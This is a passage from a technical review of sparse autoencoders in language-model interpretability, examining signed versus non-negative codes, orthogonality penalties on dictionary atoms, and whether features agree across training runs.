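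In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue that many concepts have two opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If d is the direction from female to male, a signed code can represent male and female with one atom, at strengths 1 and −1. A non-negative code needs two atoms, d and −d, and the dictionary doesn't record that they are opposite ends of the same concept.

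They trace the restriction to the last step of the encoder. Given the scores u, this step chooses the code z that minimises

½‖z − u‖² + λR(z),

where R penalises codes that aren't sparse. If R is the sum of the strengths and z can't be negative, the solution is max(u − λ, 0), a shifted ReLU. If R instead allows at most K non-zero strengths and still forbids negative ones, the solution is TopK. Dropping the sign constraint gives *AbsTopK*, which keeps the K scores with the largest absolute values. For the scores (3, −5, 1, 2) and K = 2, TopK returns (3, 0, 0, 2) and AbsTopK returns (3, −5, 0, 0).

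Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers of each of four language models. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error. Its clearest advantage was in a test that starts with a classifier trained on data where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The test removes the atoms linked to the unwanted concept and measures the resulting gain in accuracy as a fraction of the possible gain. AbsTopK scored 0.18 to 0.35, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 for TopK, and was the best in all eight layers. It was also the best in all eight on a test of whether removing one class's atoms leaves the other classes unaffected. On each of the four remaining tasks, it was the outright best in six of the eight layers, although the paper's main text implies that it was the best in all of them.

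They also steered two of the models to resist harmful requests. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the safety score rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 78.2 with TopK and 80.6 with the difference in means. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.3% to 75.9%, 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively. AbsTopK beat the other two autoencoders on both measures in all four layers tested, but the difference in means had a higher safety score than AbsTopK in three of them.

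Zhu and colleagues gave every method the same number of atoms, which favors AbsTopK. An AbsTopK autoencoder is equivalent to a TopK autoencoder with twice as many atoms, arranged in opposite pairs, because the K largest numbers among all the scores and their negatives are the K largest absolute values. Comparing it with a TopK autoencoder that has twice as many atoms would show how much of the gain comes from representing both ends of a concept with one atom and how much from having more directions.

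These results also don't show how many concepts are two-sided. The main example is a single atom that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Opposite directions can also represent unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that save space by storing two independent features in opposite directions, and a signed atom would merge those features.

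*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later introduced another activation function that lets one atom carry positive or negative evidence. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order and signs of their atoms. Sign differences have to be ignored when codes are signed, because an atom's sign is then arbitrary, as in PCA. Anyone who displays such atoms also has to show both their positive and negative ends, as with PCA's components.

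### What non-negative codes assume

Rocchi and colleagues describe concept extraction in terms of the *concept cone*, the cone that a dictionary's atoms generate, as in the geometric description of NMF. They apply this description to every method they compare, but it doesn't fit PCA. PCA's codes can be positive or negative, so its atoms span a whole subspace. With 20 orthogonal atoms, the signs of the code's entries divide that subspace into 2²⁰ (about a million) equal regions, and the cone is only one of them.

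A cone contains all sums and positive multiples of its members, but not necessarily their opposites. Non-negative codes therefore assume that each concept has a zero point where it is absent, and that increasing the concept always moves the activation in the same direction.

The cone of an overcomplete dictionary may contain every activation, because the cone fills the space when the atoms point in enough different directions. Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of a set of human-labelled concept directions lay within an autoencoder's cone, using sparse combinations of atoms. The result for DINOv2 on ImageNet was 1% for a trained autoencoder and 87% for a random one. But the trained autoencoder's codes explained 77% of the variance in the labelled concepts' strengths, compared with 27% for the random one's, so a concept's direction can lie inside the cone without the dictionary having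 found the concept.

Centring the activations can also give a one-sided concept negative values. If fur has a strength of 0 in half of the images and 2 in the rest, centring changes these to −1 and 1, and the concept now needs two non-negative atoms. Sparse autoencoders can avoid this by adding a learned constant vector, the *bias*, to every reconstruction, which moves the tip of the cone away from zero.

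With a bias, a single non-negative atom could even represent gender. Suppose "woman" has a strength of −1, "man" has a strength of 1 and most words have a strength of 0. Shifting the zero point to the female end changes these strengths to 0, 2 and 1, respectively. But the atom would then be active for almost every word, so the code would no longer be sparse. A concept needs two non-negative atoms only when the code must also be sparse and the concept's most common value lies between its two ends.

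Analysts can look for such splits in an existing dictionary by searching for pairs of atoms with a cosine near −1 that are rarely active together. One signed atom would describe a pair better if people recognise the two concepts as opposites, but unrelated concepts, such as fur and wheels, should remain separate atoms, as they are in the non-negative code.

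## Near-orthogonality when concepts outnumber dimensions

The strengths of orthogonal atoms can be read and edited separately, but there can't be more orthogonal atoms than dimensions. Most sparse autoencoders have far more atoms than dimensions, so some of their atoms must overlap. Researchers have therefore studied how much overlap a sparse code can tolerate and whether reducing it leads to better concepts.

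### Storing more features than dimensions

The usual reason for wanting so many atoms is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress artificial features and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually active, a network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features, at right angles, much as PCA would. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them.

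Suppose five features have directions of length 1, evenly spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only the first feature.

However, if the first and third features are both active, the activation is the same as when the second feature alone is active at strength 0.62. No method can distinguish these cases using the activation alone. Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, 84% do.

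### How small the overlap can be

The *coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. For k atoms in p dimensions, with k larger than p, the Welch bound gives the smallest value it can have:

μ ≥ √( (k − p) / (p(k − 1)) ).

The bound follows from VᵀV, the table of inner products between atoms of length 1. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to k. At most p of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least k²/p. The squares of all the table's entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes k to this total, so the squares of the other k(k − 1) entries add up to at least k²/p − k. These are the squared cosines between different atoms, and the largest is at least their average, which is at least (k − p)/(p(k − 1)).

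For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.0325, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

Coherence also limits how many atoms can be active if the code is to be unique. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate a classical theorem: if

s < ½(1 + 1/μ),

no activation has two different codes with at most s active atoms each. Suppose it did. Subtracting one code from the other would leave at most 2s non-zero strengths, and the atoms weighted by them would add up to zero. Let c be the size of the largest of these strengths, and project the sum onto its atom. That atom contributes c, which the other 2s − 1 have to cancel, but each of them can contribute at most μc. They can succeed only if (2s − 1)μ is at least 1, and the condition rules this out.

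At a coherence of 0.0325, the limit is 15.9, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.19, which reduces the limit to three atoms. Real dictionaries can have much higher coherence. The TopK autoencoder trained on DINOv2 in *Archetypal SAE* had a coherence of 0.728, so the guarantee covers only one active atom.

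This is a worst-case guarantee. A single pair of nearly identical atoms removes it, even if the rest of the dictionary is well spread out, and codes with more active atoms than it covers may still be unique. It also takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't imply that only one dictionary fits the data. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different atoms, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports.

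### A soft penalty on overlap

Several methods add a penalty on overlap to the autoencoder's training loss. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites an argument for doing so: an embedding has infinitely many decompositions, so a dictionary that isn't nearly orthogonal may miss the true features. Miller and colleagues penalise the squared inner product of every pair of atoms:

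loss = ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ (vᵢᵀvⱼ)²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike PCA's constraint, this lets two atoms overlap if doing so reduces the reconstruction error enough.

The Welch argument also limits what this penalty can achieve. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. At that size, the squared cosines between one atom and all the others must sum to at least 27.4 on average, and random directions give about 28.4. The penalty can therefore barely improve on random directions, but it can remove the extra overlap that arises when training makes many atoms point in similar directions.

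Their aim was to edit one concept without disturbing the rest. Raising one atom's strength by δ also shifts the projections onto any atoms that overlap with it. Miller and colleagues compare the model's output after such an edit with the output that a perfectly isolated edit would give. Averaged over all atoms, the expected squared difference is at most

½‖A‖² (B + δ²(k − 1)m),

where A is the matrix that turns strengths into output scores, ‖A‖ is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1, B is the interference already present before the edit, and m is the average squared cosine between different atoms.

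Reducing the overlap therefore lowers the upper bound on spill-over. But (k − 1)m is at least 27.4 for a dictionary of this size, so the bound stays high even for the best possible atoms. The bound also counts every projection, while a TopK autoencoder discards nearly all the small ones. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Swapping names in word problems

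The experiment had three steps:

1. Take a published TopK autoencoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 active atoms per token, and train it further on mathematical word problems. Do this with four penalty strengths: λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.
2. Freeze the atoms and insert the autoencoder into the language model, so that later layers receive only its reconstructions.
3. Fine-tune the model's attention weights and the encoder around the frozen atoms, using the same word problems.

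The overlap between atoms fell as λ increased. The four models did not differ significantly in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, or in how well a language model could match descriptions of atoms to text that activates them.

Miller and colleagues then found 12 atoms that represent men's first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men. Wherever the atom for the original name was active, they set its strength to zero and activated another name's atom at strength 200. Trying every pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without a penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

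This shows that edits took effect more reliably, but the evidence that they had fewer side effects is weaker. The share of the original wording that survived the edit was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two intermediate penalties, and 0.773 with the strictest. The test also couldn't show whether edits to more relevant concepts stay isolated because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a man's name has no bearing on the arithmetic. In a smaller test with animals, accuracy after the swap rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. In Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often.

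The strictest penalty also had a drawback, because the autoencoder used only about two thirds as many atoms as it did without a penalty. Miller and colleagues trained one autoencoder per setting, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

The most important qualification is that fine-tuning changed the language model itself. All four versions had the same fine-tuning, so comparing them is fair. The results show that a model can learn to work with nearly orthogonal atoms on one kind of task, but they don't show that the original Gemma represents concepts this way. Anyone who used this method on an existing model would be explaining the fine-tuned version instead of the original.

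### Penalising the nearest neighbour

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, left the language model unchanged. They wanted to prevent two errors that sparsity encourages:

- **Absorption.** A general atom stops responding where a more specific one is active. For example, an atom for words that start with E may be silent on "elephant", because the elephant atom already includes the E direction.
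- **Composition.** One atom merges independent concepts, such as "red" and "square".

Both errors reduce the number of active atoms. If the directions for red and square are orthogonal unit vectors, the merged atom (red + square)/√2 can reconstruct a red square on its own. But it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each original direction, so a penalty on overlap discourages it.

OrtSAE randomly divides its 65,536 atoms into eight groups at each training step. It finds each atom's largest cosine with any other atom in its group and penalises the average of the squares of these cosines. The penalty therefore acts on close neighbours, while the penalty of Miller and colleagues adds up the overlap of all pairs. Dividing the atoms into groups keeps the amount of computation low. A version that applies the penalty every fifth step took 4% to 11% longer to train than an autoencoder without the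 penalty.

The main baseline was BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active atoms per token instead of the exact number. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active atoms on average, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. In layer 20, the average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.354 to 0.112, close to the roughly 0.09 expected for random directions. The variance explained fell only from 84.3% to 83.6%.

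The absorption result is better evidence than the composition result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first and found that many atoms decompose into simpler parts. OrtSAE's composition score builds on this work and is the share of variance in the atoms that such a second autoencoder can explain. Nearly orthogonal atoms are hard to compress whatever they represent, so the penalty would lower this score even for meaningless atoms. The absorption test measures whether general atoms respond to the words they should.

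The paper's abstract also states that OrtSAE discovers 9% more distinct features. This figure is the share of OrtSAE atoms that had a cosine below 0.2 with every atom in the BatchTopK dictionary. The share of BatchTopK atoms with no match in the OrtSAE dictionary was 1.5%. A random direction would also meet this criterion, so the result doesn't show that the additional atoms represent anything.

### Do penalties harm rare features?

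Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object to penalising all close neighbours equally. The atom for a rare feature gets few chances to learn from the data, so a strong penalty could push it away from a valid direction before it settles. Their method, C²R, multiplies the squared cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour by

‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖,

where zᵢ lists the strengths of atom i across a batch of tokens. Atoms that are rarely or weakly active therefore receive a smaller penalty.

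This factor also discourages absorption. Suppose a general concept has strength 1 in ten tokens, and one of those tokens also contains a specific concept at strength 1, in an orthogonal direction. With a separate atom for each concept, the factor is √10 + 1 = 4.16. If the specific atom absorbs the general concept in that token, the factor rises to √9 + √2 = 4.41. Many autoencoders instead penalise the plain sum of the strengths, which encourages absorption because the sum falls from 11 to 10.41. Absorption also lowers the factor if the general concept rarely appears without the specific one. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs of atoms affected by absorption, and their condition for the factor to discourage it held in 88.1% of them.

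They compared the methods in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 active atoms:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with nearest atom | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Removing unwanted associations (higher is better) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| Atoms that are never active | 0.06% | 0.10% | 4.61% | 0.90% |

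The difference in absorption between OrtSAE and C²R is within the margin of error here, though it was larger on Llama 3 8B (0.098 against 0.041). The clearest difference is in the share of dead atoms, which are never active. This makes the objection that OrtSAE harms rare features plausible but doesn't establish it, because a dead atom isn't the same as an atom for a rare feature. The paper's only analysis by frequency covers 26 features for the letters of the alphabet in a BatchTopK autoencoder and doesn't compare the two penalties, so the objection remains untested.

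The Matryoshka autoencoder had the least absorption, even though it doesn't penalize overlap. It trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, so the smallest part has to learn general concepts. Its atoms overlap more than those of OrtSAE and C²R, and it reconstructs activations slightly less well. Making atoms more orthogonal reduces absorption, but it isn't the most effective method known.

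### When related concepts should overlap

Related concepts may have similar directions, as warmth and empathy do in Qwen3-8B, and a penalty on all overlap discourages a dictionary from representing that similarity. Suppose that a network represents dogs by (1, 0) and wolves by (0.8, 0.6). With orthogonal atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), every wolf has a dog strength of 0.8 and needs the second atom for whatever distinguishes wolves from dogs. If the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) instead, they overlap, but each animal needs only one.

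*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that whether two concepts should be orthogonal depends on their places in a hierarchy. It builds on earlier findings by Park and colleagues that a general concept and its more specific versions tend to occupy orthogonal subspaces, while concepts at the same level can overlap. A dictionary is *conditionally orthogonal* if

vᵢᵀvⱼ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are at different levels,

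with no constraint on concepts at the same level. The direction for "animal" would then be orthogonal to the directions that distinguish dogs and wolves from other animals, but those two could overlap. Unlike full orthogonality, this is possible in an overcomplete dictionary. Each level needs its own subspace, but a subspace can hold any number of overlapping atoms.

The paper's autoencoder, MP-SAE, uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit as its encoder. All atoms have length 1, and the algorithm chooses them one at a time:

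1. Start with the whole activation (minus a learned constant) as the residual.
2. Project the residual onto every atom and select the atom with the largest result.
3. Add that result to the atom's strength, and subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of steps.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1), and the activation is (10, 1). The projections are 10, 9.88 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two largest selects two nearly identical atoms and misses the third. Matching pursuit selects the first atom at strength 10, which leaves (0, 1). The projections are now 0, 0.28 and 1, so it selects the third atom and rebuilds the activation exactly.

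After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected, but the next atom selected may not be. If the third atom were missing, matching pursuit would select the second, despite its cosine of 0.96 with the first. The algorithm also has no information about levels. It therefore encourages conditional orthogonality but does not enforce it.

The first test used artificial data with 11 general concepts and nine specific ones. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders aligned specific concepts with their general ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the two levels separate but gave specific concepts of the same kind negative cosines that the data did not contain. Only MP-SAE recovered the structure both between and within levels, as long as concepts at the same level didn't overlap too much. The test fairly demonstrates what the standard methods miss, but its data had exactly the structure that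 MP-SAE was designed for.

On four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other autoencoders with the same number of active atoms. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because MP-SAE searches the whole dictionary once for every active atom. When the autoencoders were trained on CLIP embeddings of images and captions together, most atoms in the standard ones responded only to images or only to text, while many of MP-SAE's responded to both.

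Across the whole dictionary, MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of standard autoencoders, measured by how much a single atom can overlap in total with a group of others, but the atoms that were active together overlapped less. The lower overlap among active atoms is largely a result of how matching pursuit selects them, so it is weak evidence of how the network itself arranges concepts. It does show that a dictionary can have high coherence and still give codes whose active atoms are well separated. A penalty on every pair of atoms may therefore restrict the dictionary more than necessary. The MP-SAE paper doesn't present the method as a better autoencoder in general, and it warns that the method may suit concepts without a hierarchy poorly.

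### Orthogonal under which inner product?

Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on the inner product used to measure angles. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's predictions don't determine which inner product to use. The model scores each possible next token by the ordinary inner product of its last activation with that token's output vector. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix M and adjusting the output vectors to compensate leaves every prediction the same but can change the angles between activations. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the matrix that turns (x, y) into (x − y, y) maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Keeping the original directions and replacing the inner product xᵀy with xᵀSy, where S = MᵀM, gives the same angles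 as applying M.

Any set of linearly independent atoms is orthogonal under some inner product, so calling them orthogonal means little without a separate reason for choosing that inner product. But no inner product can make an overcomplete dictionary orthogonal. The Welch bound also holds for every inner product, because changing the inner product is equivalent to applying a linear map to the vectors, and the bound holds for any set of vectors. Changing the inner product therefore can't avoid the limit of 15 active atoms.

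Hu and colleagues set S to the inverse of the average of aaᵀ over many activations a. Under the ordinary inner product, the angles between activations for different people, places and things were centred well away from 90 degrees. Under the inner product defined by S, they were centred close to 90 degrees, and Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the new inner product captures the underlying geometry. This is weak evidence, because nearly any data would give angles close to 90 degrees. If x and y are independent activations from the same distribution as those used to estimate S, the average of xᵀSy is at most 1, while the average of xᵀSx equals the number of dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The objection to whitening in the section on PCA applies here too.

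They also trained autoencoders on activations for about 20,000 such entities, and reported that the atoms explained 99.9% of the variance and almost always met a milder version of the condition for unique codes. But a dictionary with one atom for every activation would score perfectly on both measures, because it would rebuild each activation with a single atom, and the condition for one active atom requires only that no two atoms lie on the same line. Hu and colleagues found that larger sets of activations needed larger dictionaries, as one would expect if the atoms partly memorise the data.

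*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. It pushes the encoder direction for each atom to be orthogonal to every other atom, without requiring the atoms to be orthogonal to one another. For the earlier atoms (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the encoder directions (4, −1, 1)/9 and (−2, 5, 4)/9 meet this condition exactly. Their dot products with (6, 1, 4) give the correct strengths, 3 and 1, although the atoms aren't orthogonal. If M changes the activations and the encoder compensates, these values stay the same. An overcomplete dictionary can't meet this condition exactly either, and the paper applies the penalty only to its most general atoms. The penalty greatly reduced the number of dead atoms among them, whereas penalties on the angles between atoms increased the number of dead atoms in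 the experiments of Miller and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues.

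## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, and a different random seed may lead it to a different dictionary. If so, an analyst who names the features in one dictionary may be describing an accident of a single training run. Three claims about agreement between runs are easy to confuse:

- **Stability.** Two finished dictionaries have closely matching atoms.
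- **Stabilisation.** Dictionaries that start out different become more alike during training. Brzozowski and Chung use this term to separate convergence from mere agreement at the end.
- **Identifiability.** Only one dictionary fits the data under the method's constraints.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that no other dictionary fits the data as well, because a shared starting point can also produce stability. Stabilisation shows that the data draw training towards particular atoms, but runs from other starting points might still reach different ones. An identifiable dictionary may also look unstable, because training can get stuck before finding it.

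Two runs can also learn the same atoms but produce different codes. Suppose both dictionaries contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (5, 4). One encoder might give the first and second atoms strengths of 5 and 4, while another gives the first and third atoms strengths of 2 and 5. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two atoms, but they describe it with different concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms for some inputs. The paper therefore counts an autoencoder as identifiable only if independent runs give nearly the same codes as well as nearly the same atoms.

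*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates a classical condition that rules out such alternatives. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2s, codes with at most s active atoms are unique. Low coherence gives the same guarantee. The three atoms above lie in one plane, so their spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only codes with at most one active atom.

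### Different seeds and different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They matched features between two runs by their atoms and, separately, by their encoder directions, which determine how strongly each feature responds to an activation. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

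By this definition, two runs with about 33,000 atoms each shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, a small language model. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms each, they shared only 30%. Chance can't explain the matches, because in Pythia's 768 dimensions, an atom's nearest neighbour among 33,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict where it was active. Its counterpart in the other run, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, responded to fragments inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses some features that people could interpret.

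Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activation space in a useful way but does not list the features that the model really uses. With nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. These results are evidence against the possibility that such a list exists and each run finds a different part of it, because training more autoencoders should then eventually leave few features that appear in only one. The evidence is moderate, since nine runs may be too few to show where the curve ends.

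The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 atoms into one with 768 and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the smaller dictionary had been missing information, while a rise meant that both dictionaries represented the same information. The larger dictionary had 657 features without a close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". When that feature was active, squared error was 0.59 higher than usual for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

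Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It decomposed the atom for Albert Einstein into atoms for science, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E, among others. It explained about 55% of the variance in the dictionary's atoms. Since small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones have features that can be divided further, Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

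Disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes is less troubling than disagreement between seeds. The number of atoms is one of the constraints, so even a method with a unique answer for each size could give different answers for different sizes. Changing only the seed leaves the data and the constraints the same.

### Atoms built from data points

Fel and colleagues proposed the Archetypal SAE to make runs agree. An ordinary autoencoder can place its atoms anywhere, so small changes in training may send them in different directions. The archetypal version makes every atom a weighted average of data points, the same constraint that convex-NMF uses. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 K-means centres. A relaxed version also lets each atom move a short distance from its average:

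V = CᵀW + Λ, where W ≥ 0, each column of W sums to 1, and each column of Λ has length at most δ.

The rows of C are the centres. With centres (4, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, an atom starts from (1, 1.5). If δ is 0.1, it can move up to 0.1 from that point. The codes come from an ordinary sparse encoder such as TopK.

On DINOv2, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for a TopK autoencoder. The relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for TopK, and its atoms were much closer to real activations. Its atoms also aligned better with the directions a classifier uses for its classes. On ResNet50, with about 4,000 atoms, the average best alignment was roughly 0.6, compared with 0.32 for TopK.

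Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are new. The score can't establish this because it is an average, and it would be the same if every atom had turned by 57 degrees. However, Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of matches in Pythia, one with high cosines and one with low, which makes this interpretation plausible.

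The collage test from the section on reconstruction is called "soft identifiability" in the paper. Archetypal autoencoders reached about 95% accuracy on it, but a method could pass this test even if several other dictionaries fitted the data equally well.

### What the shared start explains

In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, which places each atom exactly on one of the centres. Every run uses the same centres, so all runs start with the same dictionary. They differ in their encoder weights and data order, whereas TopK runs also start with different dictionaries.

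The comparison of random and shared starts by Brzozowski and Chung, mentioned earlier, also included archetypal autoencoders. It used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits and activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched atoms, where lower is more stable, and the variance explained:

| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
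|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder that starts from the shared centres is more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructs better. On DINOv2, its distance of 0.068 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.932, about the same as the score Fel and colleagues reported for their relaxed version. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the archetypal constraint and got results identical to the last row. Without the constraint, the two models are mathematically the same, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

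These results show that a shared start is enough to produce high stability, but not whether the constraint helps runs converge. To test that, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of dictionaries on Pythia for 50 million tokens and tracked the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. For archetypal runs with a shared start, this distance stayed close to zero throughout. With random weights and offsets, it fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35. It ended at about 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs with random starts, so the constraint slowed convergence.

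The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the archetypal model. A random average of thousands of centred points lies close to zero, which could be a poor place to start an atom. Computing separate K-means centres for each run, with a different seed or a different sample of the data, would give the runs sensible but different starting dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung used the same centres in every run.

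They also acknowledge that they used untuned default settings, that they tested only one image class and one layer of one language model, and that longer training could change the order of the methods. Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The evidence is still strong enough to set aside the reported stability as support for the constraint, because the original comparison gave only one method a shared start. The ablation doesn't affect the other results, such as the accuracy on collages or the closeness of atoms to real activations.

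A shared random seed can also make comparisons between layers misleading. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using autoencoders published by Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that these autoencoders all started from the same seed, and they argue that the matches probably depend on that shared seed.

### Why centring changes cosine scores

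Cosines measure angles from the origin, so vectors that are all far from the origin in the same direction have cosines near 1. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect on K-means centres. For Pythia, the average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.362 before they subtracted the mean activation and 0.002 afterwards. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. These figures compare centres within a single set, so they are not stability scores, but they show how similar two unrelated atoms can look if both start from uncentred data.

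A simple calculation explains the size of the effect. If μ is the mean and the centres deviate from it in unrelated directions by a typical length d, their average cosine is roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d²).

A value of 0.362 therefore means that the mean accounts for about 36% of a typical centre's squared length. NMF has a similar problem, because its non-negative atoms also have high cosines when they are unrelated.

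Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. That raises doubts about the notebook's scores but doesn't prove that the paper's full experiments omitted the step.

The paper's figures suggest that a common offset can explain only a small part of the 0.927. For atoms of length 1, the average cosine between randomly paired atoms can't exceed 1 divided by the dictionary's stable rank. The relaxed archetypal dictionary had a stable rank of 5.89, which limits the average to 0.17. Two unrelated dictionaries of this kind would score above 0.17 because matching selects the closest pairs, but the shared start is a much better explanation for most of the agreement.

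### Computing better codes

Disagreement between seeds may come partly from the encoder. An ordinary autoencoder computes each code in a single pass and then uses it to update the atoms, so a poor code leads to a poor update. *Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder and instead solves a small optimisation problem for every activation, with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty also makes the selected strengths too small, so the method recalculates them without it before each update. Another penalty discourages atoms that are active together from becoming nearly identical.

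On artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample, the new method recovered the true atoms almost perfectly in all 16 settings. A TopK autoencoder's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common features, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288 features. Solving for better codes after training improved the codes when the dictionary was good, but it couldn't make up for a bad dictionary.

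Matched atoms from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across two vision models and two small language models. This was only 1.9% better than the strongest alternative, but agreement between codes improved by 13.3%. The extra optimisation slows training, and the experiments did not include models with billions of parameters.

In the artificial data, across methods and settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms, and agreement between codes had a correlation of 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. All these runs had different seeds, so the correlations don't show whether stability is informative for runs with a shared start.

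Duplicate atoms can also inflate agreement. On CLIP, the full method had an average cosine of 0.78. Without the penalty on similar atoms, the average rose to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 atoms were duplicates. Stability scores should therefore be reported with the number of distinct atoms.

Proofs that only one answer exists need assumptions about the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* requires the atoms that occur in the data to preserve lengths approximately:

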